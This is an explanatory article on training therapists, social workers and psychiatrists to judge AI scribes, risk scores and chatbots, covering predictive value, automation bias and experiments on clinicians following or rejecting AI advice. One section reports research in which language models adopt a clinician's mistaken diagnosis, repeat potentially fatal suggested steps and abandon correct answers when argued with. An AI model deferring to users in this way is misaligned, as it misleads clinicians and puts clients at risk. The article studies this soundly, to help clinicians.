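# Teaching Therapists and Other Human Service Professionals the Limits of AI and When to Override It

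## The AI tools clinicians use and the judgements they must make about them

Psychologists, social workers and other human service professionals increasingly use software that drafts their notes, estimates their clients' risk, suggests diagnoses and sends alerts between appointments. The output is often right but sometimes wrong, and the professional is answerable for the decision either way. Teaching people to work with these tools means teaching them the tools' limits and when to override them. Most experiments on this have studied physicians, and research on therapists and social workers began later.

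In an ordinary case, a counsellor at a community clinic finishes her fourth session of the day and opens the client's record. A recording tool has drafted the note, which lists low mood, poor sleep and "no safety concerns". Another program has labelled the client "low risk" based on his history and the questionnaire he filled in on arrival. But ten minutes before the session ended, he told her that his family would manage better without him and that he had been counting his tablets. She has to correct the note and decide how much weight to give the label and whether to ring him before the evening.

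The term "human service providers" covers psychologists, counsellors, social workers, psychiatrists and case workers. Their powers differ, and so does the damage a wrong AI suggestion can do. A psychiatrist can prescribe or arrange a hospital admission, while a therapist mostly decides what to ask and what to try next. A child protection case worker may decide whether anyone visits a child's home.

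### The kinds of tool

The note and the label in the counsellor's case come from different kinds of system. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in mental health care, separates generative AI, which produces new content such as text, from systems that classify or predict from existing data. The counsellor can check a drafted note against her memory of the session, but she can judge the tool's probabilities only by its record over many clients, because no single session can show whether they are accurate.

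An AI scribe transcribes the session, then uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that produces fluent answers by predicting what comes next, to condense the transcript into a clinical note. The clinician must decide whether the note is accurate before it enters the record. In *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026) cite early studies and industry reports in which scribes cut time spent on notes by 40 to 60% in some settings, figures they call preliminary. Checking the note takes up some of the time saved, and it doesn't catch every error. A work group of psychologists points out in the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) that nobody can spot an omission without already knowing what should be there. A counsellor who has just heard a client mention their tablets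 can notice if the note leaves that out, but a colleague who later takes over the case with only the note cannot.

Decision support software offers a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion. Roca and colleagues describe one such product, Psypilot. The client fills in standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, and a broader screening form that covers matters such as sleep and social circumstances. The program converts relevant parts of the case into numerical representations of their meaning and uses these to find related passages in a database of clinical guidelines and other curated material, which may also include the clinician's own session notes. A language model then drafts a suggestion from those passages and lists the references so that the clinician can look them up. The clinician must decide whether the suggestion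 fits this client, because the questionnaires may have missed some of the client's circumstances. Roca and colleagues add that the platform as a whole still needs independent evaluation in routine practice.

A risk score is the simplest form of decision support. It turns demographic details, questionnaire answers and past records into a probability or a category. If the output is a category, somebody has chosen the cut-off between "low" and "high", and the clinician rarely sees that choice. Case workers use such scores too. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced one for the staff who screen calls about child maltreatment. Roca and colleagues stress the difference between prediction and decision. A score estimates what may happen to people with similar data. Whether to telephone, visit, refer or wait is a separate decision that depends on how much each step would burden or harm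 the client.

Monitoring systems track clients between appointments. In routine outcome monitoring, the client answers a short questionnaire at regular intervals, and the software compares the scores with expected progress. Passive sensing instead infers the client's state from phone or wearable data, such as movement, sleep regularity and how often the person communicates. The therapist receives a chart or an alert and must decide whether it reflects a real change in the client and whether to act before the next session.

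General chatbots such as ChatGPT have no fixed input or output. Johnson (2026), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, asked about twelve tasks, including administrative documents, translation, treatment planning, formal diagnosis, informal supervision and the clinician's own emotional support. A clinician who uses one program for all of these cannot rely on a single accuracy figure and must judge each task separately. The clinician must also decide what information to enter. In an October 2025 survey by the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, a US credentialing body, 13.3% of those who used AI for work had entered protected health information such as names, diagnoses or notes, and about a tenth of that group said the tool did not comply with US health privacy law.

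Clients use chatbots too. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes an American Psychological Association survey in which 77% of US psychologists said they have patients who use AI, some of them for company or to diagnose themselves. A therapist may therefore have to judge a chatbot's suggestion that she didn't ask for, without having seen the prompt that produced it.

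### How many clinicians use AI, and how many have had training

*Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey, covering psychotherapists, psychologists, counsellors, psychiatrists and others in 30 countries. Vernmark and Andersson worked with the Swedish Psychological Association on *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (2026). The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) covers psychiatrists. The association corrected its figures on use in June 2026.

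| Survey | Respondents and date | Use of AI | Training and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues | 766 professionals who provide psychotherapy, January–March 2026 | 54.6% had at some time used generative AI in psychotherapy practice | 81.1% reported no professional training in AI (question covered the past 12 months) |
| Vernmark and Andersson | 1,077 psychologists and psychology students in Sweden, January–February 2026 | 30.5% used generative AI at work daily or weekly; more than a third never had | Rated their competence with generative AI below their general digital competence |
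| American Psychiatric Association | More than 2,000 psychiatrists in the US and Canada, January–February 2026 | 20% used AI for clinical notes; 40% had not used it in their practice | 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training |
| Johnson | 278 mental health professionals in Australia, September 2025–April 2026 | 43.5% used AI daily for administrative or clinician-support tasks; 33.1% daily for client-facing tasks | Insufficient training or support was a common concern |
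| National Register of Health Service Psychologists | 528 respondents, mostly licensed psychologists, October 2025 | 56.9% had used AI for work in the past six months | 81.6% wanted the Register to provide training |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because they variously measure whether clinicians have ever used AI, used it within six months or use it daily. About half of the clinicians who answer such surveys seem to have tried AI in their work, and a smaller group seems to use it routinely. The true share could well be lower, because people interested in AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Blease and colleagues used a convenience sample, more than half of it German and 98% of it from high-income countries. Physicians seem to use AI more. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 respondents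 used it professionally, double the share in 2023.

The evidence on training is thinner than it looks in the table. Only two of the five surveys report training that respondents had used. In the National Register's survey, 49.1% had used webinars and 10.2% had used videos, but these figures don't show how much they learned. The Swedish, Australian and psychiatric surveys record worry about training or limited self-rated competence. Blease and colleagues asked only about the past 12 months, so their figures would count someone who took a course two years earlier as untrained. Still, four in five had no recent training, which is a large share given that more than half the sample had used the tools in clinical work. Among those users, 41.9% had used AI for help with treatment planning, about as many as had used it for administration (41.4%), so AI is no longer just a clerical aid for this group.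 Most of them (84.7%) used ChatGPT, and only 1.9% named Heidi, an AI scribe built for clinics.

These surveys have two gaps that matter for teaching. Blease and colleagues asked about deliberate use of generative AI, so their survey does not count risk scores built into a record system, which clinicians may not think of as AI. Case workers are not a separate group in any of the five surveys. Social workers are included, but Blease and colleagues included only those who provide psychotherapy.

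In the National Register's survey, 96.6% of users said they review or edit AI-generated content before official use. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many errors they find.

### Measuring how good a tool is

A clinician who wants to know what a "low risk" label or an alert is worth needs four quantities. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome (those who will attempt suicide, say, or drop out of treatment) whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it correctly leaves alone. The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group being assessed. Positive predictive value, which is what the person reading an alert actually wants to know, is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct:

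positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line counts the correct alerts and the bottom line counts all alerts. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 clients, of whom 20 will attempt suicide in the coming year, a base rate of 2%. The clinic's tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 16 of the 20 and also flags 98 of the 980 who will not make an attempt. Of the 114 alerts, 16 are correct, which gives a positive predictive value of 14%. If the same tool were used in a crisis service where 200 of 1,000 clients will make an attempt, it would produce 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones. The positive predictive value would rise to 67% because the base rate is higher there.

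The "low risk" label needs the same scrutiny. At the first clinic, 886 clients receive it and 4 of them will attempt suicide, so the label is right for 99.5% of those who get it. But a program that called every client low risk would already be right 98% of the time. For the same reason, a clinician can learn little from an accuracy figure alone. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites accuracy rates between 83% and nearly 100% for machine diagnosis of conditions from anxiety to schizophrenia. A clinician cannot work out from these rates how many of the alerts on her own caseload would be false.

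What of the client who has been counting his tablets? The 2% base rate describes everyone at the clinic, and he has just told the counsellor something that most of them have not. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one in four clients who say such things will make an attempt. Of 1,000 people like him, 250 will attempt suicide and the tool will label 50 of those low risk; of the other 750 it will label 675 low risk. That leaves 50 attempts among 725 reassuring labels, or about 7%, more than three times the clinic's average. The label has lowered her estimate, and the client is still at raised risk. (The sum assumes that the tool performs as well on people like him as on everyone else, which she would have no way of checking that afternoon.)

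### Override and calibrated reliance

An override is a clinician's decision to do something other than what the AI suggests, even in a small way. The counsellor overrides the scribe when she rewrites a line of the note, and she overrides the risk label when she rings the client and asks him directly about suicide.

Following an AI tool can hurt someone, and so can overriding it. If she accepts the label and it is wrong, a man in danger goes home without a safety plan. This is a commission error, an action taken on a wrong suggestion. Van Zyl also describes the omission error, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence against it, can lead to either error. A therapist who likes how the sessions are going may override a correct warning that the client is getting worse, and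 continue a failing treatment for two months. A psychiatrist who overrides a correct "low risk" estimate may put a patient through an unnecessary hospital admission, after which the patient may say less to the next clinician who asks.

Researchers measure these mistakes separately. Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions that a clinician follows, and under-reliance is the share of right suggestions that she rejects. If a tool makes 100 yes-or-no suggestions and 80 are right, a therapist who follows them all has an over-reliance of 100%, an under-reliance of zero, and 80 correct decisions. A colleague who overrides 30 of them, 15 wrong and 15 right, has an over-reliance of 25% and an under-reliance of 19%. He also makes 80 correct decisions, because he corrects 15 of the tool's errors and introduces 15 of his own. His clients are better off only if the errors he corrects would have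 done more harm than the ones he introduces, so a course that only teaches clinicians to override more often might not improve care.

The aim is calibrated reliance, which means trusting a tool as far as its accuracy on the task at hand warrants. In the National Register's survey, 63% disagreed at least somewhat with the statement "I trust AI", but a general attitude is not enough to decide what to do with a particular note or score. Clinicians seem to draw finer distinctions in long interviews. Blease and colleagues cite an interview study of 18 US psychotherapists who trusted generative AI for documentation and brainstorming but not when it touched clinical judgement. Such caution about stakes is sensible, but calibration depends on accuracy, and a low-stakes summary can be full of mistakes while a high-stakes risk score can be more accurate than the person reading it. To calibrate her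 trust, a counsellor would need to know how often the tool is wrong for clients like hers, and in many clinics nobody has given her that number.

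## Why clinicians follow wrong suggestions and reject right ones

A clinician who doesn't know a tool's error rate still has to decide whether to follow its suggestions. In experiments, clinicians accept many wrong suggestions and reject a fair number of right ones. Most participants were physicians or medical students. The study closest to therapy tested psychiatrists choosing antidepressants. None of the experiments below tested counsellors or social workers, so applying the results to them takes some guesswork.

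### From the cockpit to the clinic

Most early research on automation bias came from aviation and process control, where people and machines share the job of monitoring for faults. A pilot who watches a warning light instead of the engine readings will miss any fault that doesn't trigger the light (an omission error), and may shut down a healthy engine when the light comes on by mistake (a commission error). Mosier and colleagues attributed both errors to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on bias in hiring software, still defines automation bias this way.

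*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. In some scenarios the software flagged that drug. In others it failed to flag it and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, and in the rest it gave no alerts. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without alerts and 8% with correct alerts. With faulty alerts, they missed it in 78% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7% without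 alerts. The students had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should double-check, and they could open a drug reference from the same screen.

The omission figure is the more worrying one for therapists. Students who knew that nothing was checking their work caught half the dangers, while those who thought the software was checking caught fewer than a quarter. A therapist could relax in the same way when a monitoring system has sent no alert about a client or when a drafted note reads "no safety concerns." According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal.

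### What overall accuracy hides

Over-reliance (the share of wrong suggestions a clinician follows) and under-reliance (the share of right ones the clinician rejects) also show what kind of help the clinician needs. Suppose a tool suggests whether each of 20 new referrals needs an urgent appointment, and it is right about 14 of them. Clinician A accepts every suggestion and gets 14 right. Clinician B rejects five right suggestions but corrects five of the six wrong ones, so she also gets 14 right. A's over-reliance is 100% (six of six) and his under-reliance is zero, while B's over-reliance is 17% (one of six) and her under-reliance is 36% (five of 14). A needs practice in spotting wrong suggestions, and B needs to learn where the tool is better than she is.

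For yes-or-no suggestions, a clinician's accuracy depends on these rates and on the accuracy of the tool:

clinician's accuracy = tool's accuracy × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − tool's accuracy) × (1 − over-reliance)

If an update makes the tool right 95% of the time and neither clinician changes their habits, A's accuracy rises to 95%, while B's falls to 65% because more of the suggestions she rejects are now right. If the clinic instead starts seeing a different group of clients and the tool's accuracy drops to 50%, A's accuracy also drops to 50%, while B's reaches 74%. No fixed amount of scepticism suits every tool, so a clinician whose habits work well with one tool can do badly with the next.

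The over-reliance rate is also hard to measure, because a decent tool makes few errors. With only six wrong suggestions, one decision changes the rate by 17 percentage points. Several of the experiments below have this problem.

### Following wrong advice

In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 21 clinicians and trainees, 11 of whom had completed their medical training. Their software, ADIS, labels sentences in a child's notes that match the official criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis by counting the labels. Each participant read four real, de-identified cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Participants did not know that the software's suggestion was wrong for two of the study's eight cases.

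Participants decided correctly 62.5% of the time when the software's advice was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was incorrect. Trainees were right in 68.75% of decisions with correct advice and in none with incorrect advice. Clinicians who had finished training were right in 56.25% of decisions with correct advice and 66.67% with incorrect advice. Participants were no less confident when the advice was incorrect, averaging 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.31 when it was correct.

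These percentages rest on only ten decisions made with wrong advice, four of them by trainees. Six of the ten concerned one child, River, whose notes mistakenly still included a sentence stating that River had autism. The software suggested no autism, and two of the six participants who saw that suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without it. The difference between trainees and trained clinicians was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it depends on four decisions by trainees and needs to be replicated before anyone designs a course around it.

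A Swedish study of ear infections in children has far more data. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 primary care physicians and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, each for 30 seconds. Participants chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the same images in a new order with invented "AI" probabilities, which favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. It rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 images with correct advice, but fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice.

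Over-reliance was therefore at most 75%. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because most participants had misjudged those three images before they saw any advice, and some may have settled on a wrong diagnosis that the AI hadn't suggested. It is more telling to look at the 322 decisions that had been right before the wrong advice appeared. Participants changed 174 of them (54%) to a wrong diagnosis. Some of this was probably ordinary inconsistency, since participants also abandoned about 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. Under-reliance on the other 18 images was between 17% and 22%. (The paper's accuracy figures imply the lower number and its counts of individual decisions the higher one.)

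An earlier experiment with radiologists found a larger gap. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult mammograms without a suggestion, and some of the gap may come from the images themselves.

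### Rejecting right advice

The study closest to mental health care found that ignoring good advice hurt clinicians' choices more than following bad advice did. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients with depression. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a poor one, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

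The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without recommendations and 0.356 with them, so the tool made no overall difference. Poor recommendations lowered the average to 0.299, while good ones raised it only to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. A clinician who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

The clinicians' caution was partly reasonable. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the product of a different model, so the clinicians could not learn from one case how far to trust the next. Depression also often has several reasonable treatments, and in some cases the clinicians rejected the recommended drug but chose another acceptable one. Therapists would have the same difficulty judging whether they were right to reject a suggested treatment.

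Clinicians can also fail to benefit from a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used an older model, but a better one helps only if clinicians accept more of its right answers.

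Under-reliance also occurs with a real AI system whose errors researchers did not plant. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), 33 ophthalmologists diagnosed 154 photographs of the retina, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. Their accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. When they changed a diagnosis, they corrected an error 70.4% of the time and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 6.3% of the time. Of the diagnoses they kept, 19.5% were errors that the AI's advice could have corrected, and 3.5% were right answers they kept despite a wrong suggestion. Keeping a diagnosis hurt their accuracy more than changing one did, though the reverse could have been true with a worse AI.

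*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, uses the term algorithmic aversion for the tendency to reject a system's information. Its causes are less well studied than those of automation bias, but familiarity with the technology may be one. Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians how familiar they were with machine learning. Those who answered "not at all" picked the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who answered "extremely". The more familiar clinicians were more confident but slightly less accurate. These results suggest that a course could produce sceptics who reject too much. They don't show that learning about AI makes clinicians worse, because familiarity was self-rated and participants were recruited through social media.

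### Adapting advice

Clinicians can also use part of a suggestion. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, an experiment conducted from October to December 2025. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and treating it includes deciding how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give. They analyzed responses from 228 US critical care physicians, who each worked through up to six difficult cases, one of them without AI. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. The AI had done well on hospital records overall but worse on complex patients, so much of its advice in these cases was poor.

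Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Unaided physicians made an optimal choice in 47.1% of decisions, which was not significantly different from 56.3% (p = 0.077). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the AI helped, but it shows that physicians can do much better than the advice they receive.

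They did so largely by adjusting the recommendation. The treatments formed a grid, with fluids on one axis and blood pressure drugs on the other. When a recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

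The same physicians also relied too heavily on the AI. They chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase was no smaller for poor recommendations than for good ones. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive advice to help, but physicians who saw two or three options to consider made optimal choices in only 47.9% of decisions. Those who saw a list of options to avoid made optimal choices in 42.9%, and they avoided good treatments that the AI had wrongly listed.

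Therapists will get this kind of advice more often than yes-or-no labels. If an AI suggests that a client with panic attacks should travel alone by train next week, the therapist might keep the idea but start with a one-stop trip with a friend. Under the two reliance rates, that would count as a rejection, even though the suggestion shaped the plan. We don't know whether therapists improve poor plans as well as these physicians did.

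### Which causes have been tested

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Anchoring means that the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Sánchez describes calibrated reliance as forming hypotheses before consulting the system, and uncalibrated reliance as letting its output anchor judgement, but offers this as a framework, not a finding. None of the experiments above compared clinicians who saw the AI's answer first with clinicians who saw it second. In the ear study, every participant made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, yet they still gave up over half of their correct diagnoses when the AI's advice was wrong. So anchoring on the AI's answer can't be the whole explanation, though participants may have forgotten their own diagnosis by the time they saw the image again.

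Reduced checking has more support as an explanation. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued from aviation research that people with automated cues put less effort into looking for other information. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in personnel selection, describes flight-simulator studies in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, which fits the idea that the bias depends partly on effort. Crews were as prone to it as people deciding alone, so adding a second person does not guarantee protection. More checking may not be enough either. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still made commission errors, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

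Lyell and colleagues directly tested whether workload affects automation bias. They compared simple scenarios, with three drugs to prescribe, with complex ones that had eight, and interrupted some students with a dose calculation. Neither complexity nor interruptions made a measurable difference to automation bias. In contrast, the reviews that van Zyl cites found more automation bias under time pressure, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* holds that people miss the most errors when a system has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. The setting may explain the disagreement, because nine practice scenarios put less strain on a student than a day of back-to-back clients puts on a counsellor.

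The idea that clinicians follow wrong suggestions out of deference to apparent authority is still largely conjecture. The psychiatrists who knew least about machine learning followed its suggestions most, as one would expect if they were deferring to it, but they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. A proper test would give clinicians the same wrong suggestion but attribute it to different sources, such as a supervisor, a trainee or a computer.

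Fluent wording matters most for therapists, since most of those who use generative AI in their clinical work use ChatGPT, and a confident, well-written paragraph may seem better reasoned than it is. None of these experiments compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same wrong suggestion. The closest evidence comes from Jacobs and colleagues, who varied the explanation given with each recommendation. An empty explanation, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes, had no clear effect. Only explanations that listed four details of the patient's history lowered scores on poor recommendations clearly below the unaided level, to 0.262. Relevant-looking reasons may therefore make bad advice more persuasive. Wrong advice can also mislead without good prose, as it did in the ear study, where participants saw only probabilities.

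### What experience protects against

Experienced clinicians tend to handle wrong advice better. The table shows the share of correct decisions with right and wrong advice in the three studies that compared experience levels this way.

| Study and group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leroy and colleagues: still in training | 68.75% | 0% (4 decisions) |
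| Leroy and colleagues: training completed | 56.25% | 66.67% (6 decisions) |
| Hedman and colleagues: medical students | 83% | 17% |
| Hedman and colleagues: 11 or more years of experience | 87% | 36% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Greater skill explains part of this advantage. Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong advice did not mislead the most experienced physicians, because an index of automation bias was below 1 for that group. Yet on the three images with wrong advice, the group's accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, while the students' fell from 35% to 17%. The two drops were about the same size, so the experienced physicians remained more accurate than the students because they were more accurate to begin with.

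In one small study, false AI findings did not sway very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked a false finding, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. With only nine readers in the study, this result may reflect a few unusually steady people.

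Experience can also make clinicians less likely to accept good advice. In the study by Guo and colleagues, trainee ophthalmologists changed 75.4% of their diagnoses when the AI's top prediction contradicted them, while experts changed 42.6%. The trainees' accuracy improved the most, from 51.5% to 75.5%, and every group finished between 72% and 76%. In the autism study, the trained clinicians rejected seven of 16 correct suggestions and the trainees rejected five of 16, a difference in the same direction but based on too few decisions to be conclusive.

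Neither clinical experience nor knowledge of AI reliably protects clinicians from wrong suggestions. Sánchez notes that a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Years of practice may protect therapists less than they protect radiologists, because a radiologist can often compare a reading with a later biopsy, while a therapist may never learn whether a client who stopped coming got better or worse.

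## What clinicians need to know about how AI tools fail

A therapist can learn how AI tools usually fail and look for those errors, even without feedback on how her clients fared. Researchers have measured some of these failures well and others hardly at all. They have tested few of the checks suggested below, most of which follow from what causes each error.

### Invented content

A language model writes what is likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. Mental health notes often include a line such as "client denies suicidal thoughts", so an AI scribe could add one after a session in which nobody mentioned suicide. A colleague reading the note would assume the counsellor had asked.

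Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Generative AI in psychiatric education*, argue that content invented by AI may go undetected for longer in psychiatry than in other specialties, because psychiatrists have few scans or laboratory results that could contradict it. They don't say how often this happens, and figures for therapy notes are hard to find. The closest measurement is in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which compared six scribes for primary care. None was consistently free of errors, but the testers saw no mistakes in names or numbers. This is only mildly reassuring, because errors that involve neither can still be serious, such as a note saying that a client denied suicidal thoughts when the client did not.

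The counsellor can check each sentence about what the client said or denied against the transcript, and she should delete any she can't find there. When a chatbot makes a claim about a treatment, she can open the cited source and see whether the claim is there.

### Omissions

An AI scribe has to leave out most of a conversation, and it can omit a passing remark, such as the one about counting tablets. All six scribes in the comparison left things out.

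AI tools can also fail by leaving out advice that a patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025; current version includes tests from 2026) tested AI systems on 100 cases adapted from primary care physicians' real requests for a specialist's opinion. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The scoring was strict, and often counted an action as missing if the system implied it but didn't state it. The cases covered ten specialties, but not psychiatry.

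Before opening a draft note, a clinician can write down the three or four things from the session that the next reader must know, then check whether the note includes them. She can do the same with a treatment plan by first listing what she would expect a good colleague to include.

A fuller note doesn't necessarily lead to more action. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Patients had the same average depression score whether their physician used an AI scribe, a human scribe or none. AI-scribed notes averaged 13,629 characters, against 7,932 for notes written without a scribe in the same period. Castro and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the notes, and it found more psychiatric symptoms in the AI-scribed ones. Yet 14% of AI-scribed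 visits led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral, compared with 17% of visits with a human scribe and 17% of visits without a scribe.

Castro and colleagues suggest that physicians may become less active when an AI scribe writes their notes. The evidence for this is weak. Most of the gap came from diagnosis codes (9% against 12%), while prescriptions and referrals did not differ significantly, so physicians may have coded depression less often without treating it less often. Physicians who adopted scribes early may also have differed from their colleagues in ways the records didn't show. A therapist is less likely than a family doctor to overlook low mood, since it is often the reason for the appointment. It would still take her little time to ask herself, before she signs a note, what she intends to do about each symptom in it.

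### Agreement with the clinician's mistaken view

Suppose a counsellor thinks her client's poor concentration is due to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but she hasn't asked about his drinking. If she tells a chatbot her theory and asks for a plan, it may give her a sensible-looking ADHD plan that never mentions alcohol.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations. They first gave each model the case alone, then gave it the case with either an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps or a misleading list that lacked the correct diagnosis and included harmful steps. Each time, they told the model to do its own analysis.

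With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis among their suggestions more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. The misleading list lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and not at all for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Clinicians had rated some of the misleading steps as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at that setting.

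A model that resists a clinician's mistakes may also resist her corrections. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so 6 to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the argument was right, they changed their answer only about 27% of the time. A clinician therefore can't conclude much from whether a chatbot agrees with her after an argument.

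Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask the model for its view before giving their own. The model's answer could then influence the clinician instead, so she might first write down her own view without sharing it. They also tested input that began with an admission of doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". With this wording, three newer models regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and still benefited from expert input, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. The cases were medical and the exchanges were mostly simulated, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is when a therapist describes a client.

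### Missing tone, body language and history

When a client looks at the floor, says nothing for a while and then answers, "I'm fine," a model that works from the transcript receives only those two words. Unless somebody gives it his history, it also has no record that he said the same thing a week before an overdose.

According to *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, clinicians in early trials at two US health systems worried that AI-written notes could miss patients' emotions, their uncertainty and the details of their stories. These impressions don't show how often the notes missed such things. The same article warns that errors in AI-written notes may be more uniform and harder to notice than clinicians' own, and so may carry over into later records.

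Before reading the draft, the clinician can guard against this by writing a line about how the client looked and sounded. With a chatbot, she can ask herself what she knows about the client that she hasn't typed in. If any of it would change a colleague's opinion, the chatbot's answer isn't worth much yet.

### Race, dialect and culture

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with kinds of speech that were rare in its training recordings. In African American English, a client who says "I been stopped drinking", with the stress on "been", means he stopped a long time ago. A transcript loses the stress, so a note based on it may say he has only just stopped. Models can make similar mistakes about culture. If a widow says she hears her husband's voice when she prays, a model might suggest psychosis, while a therapist who knows her community might recognise ordinary mourning.

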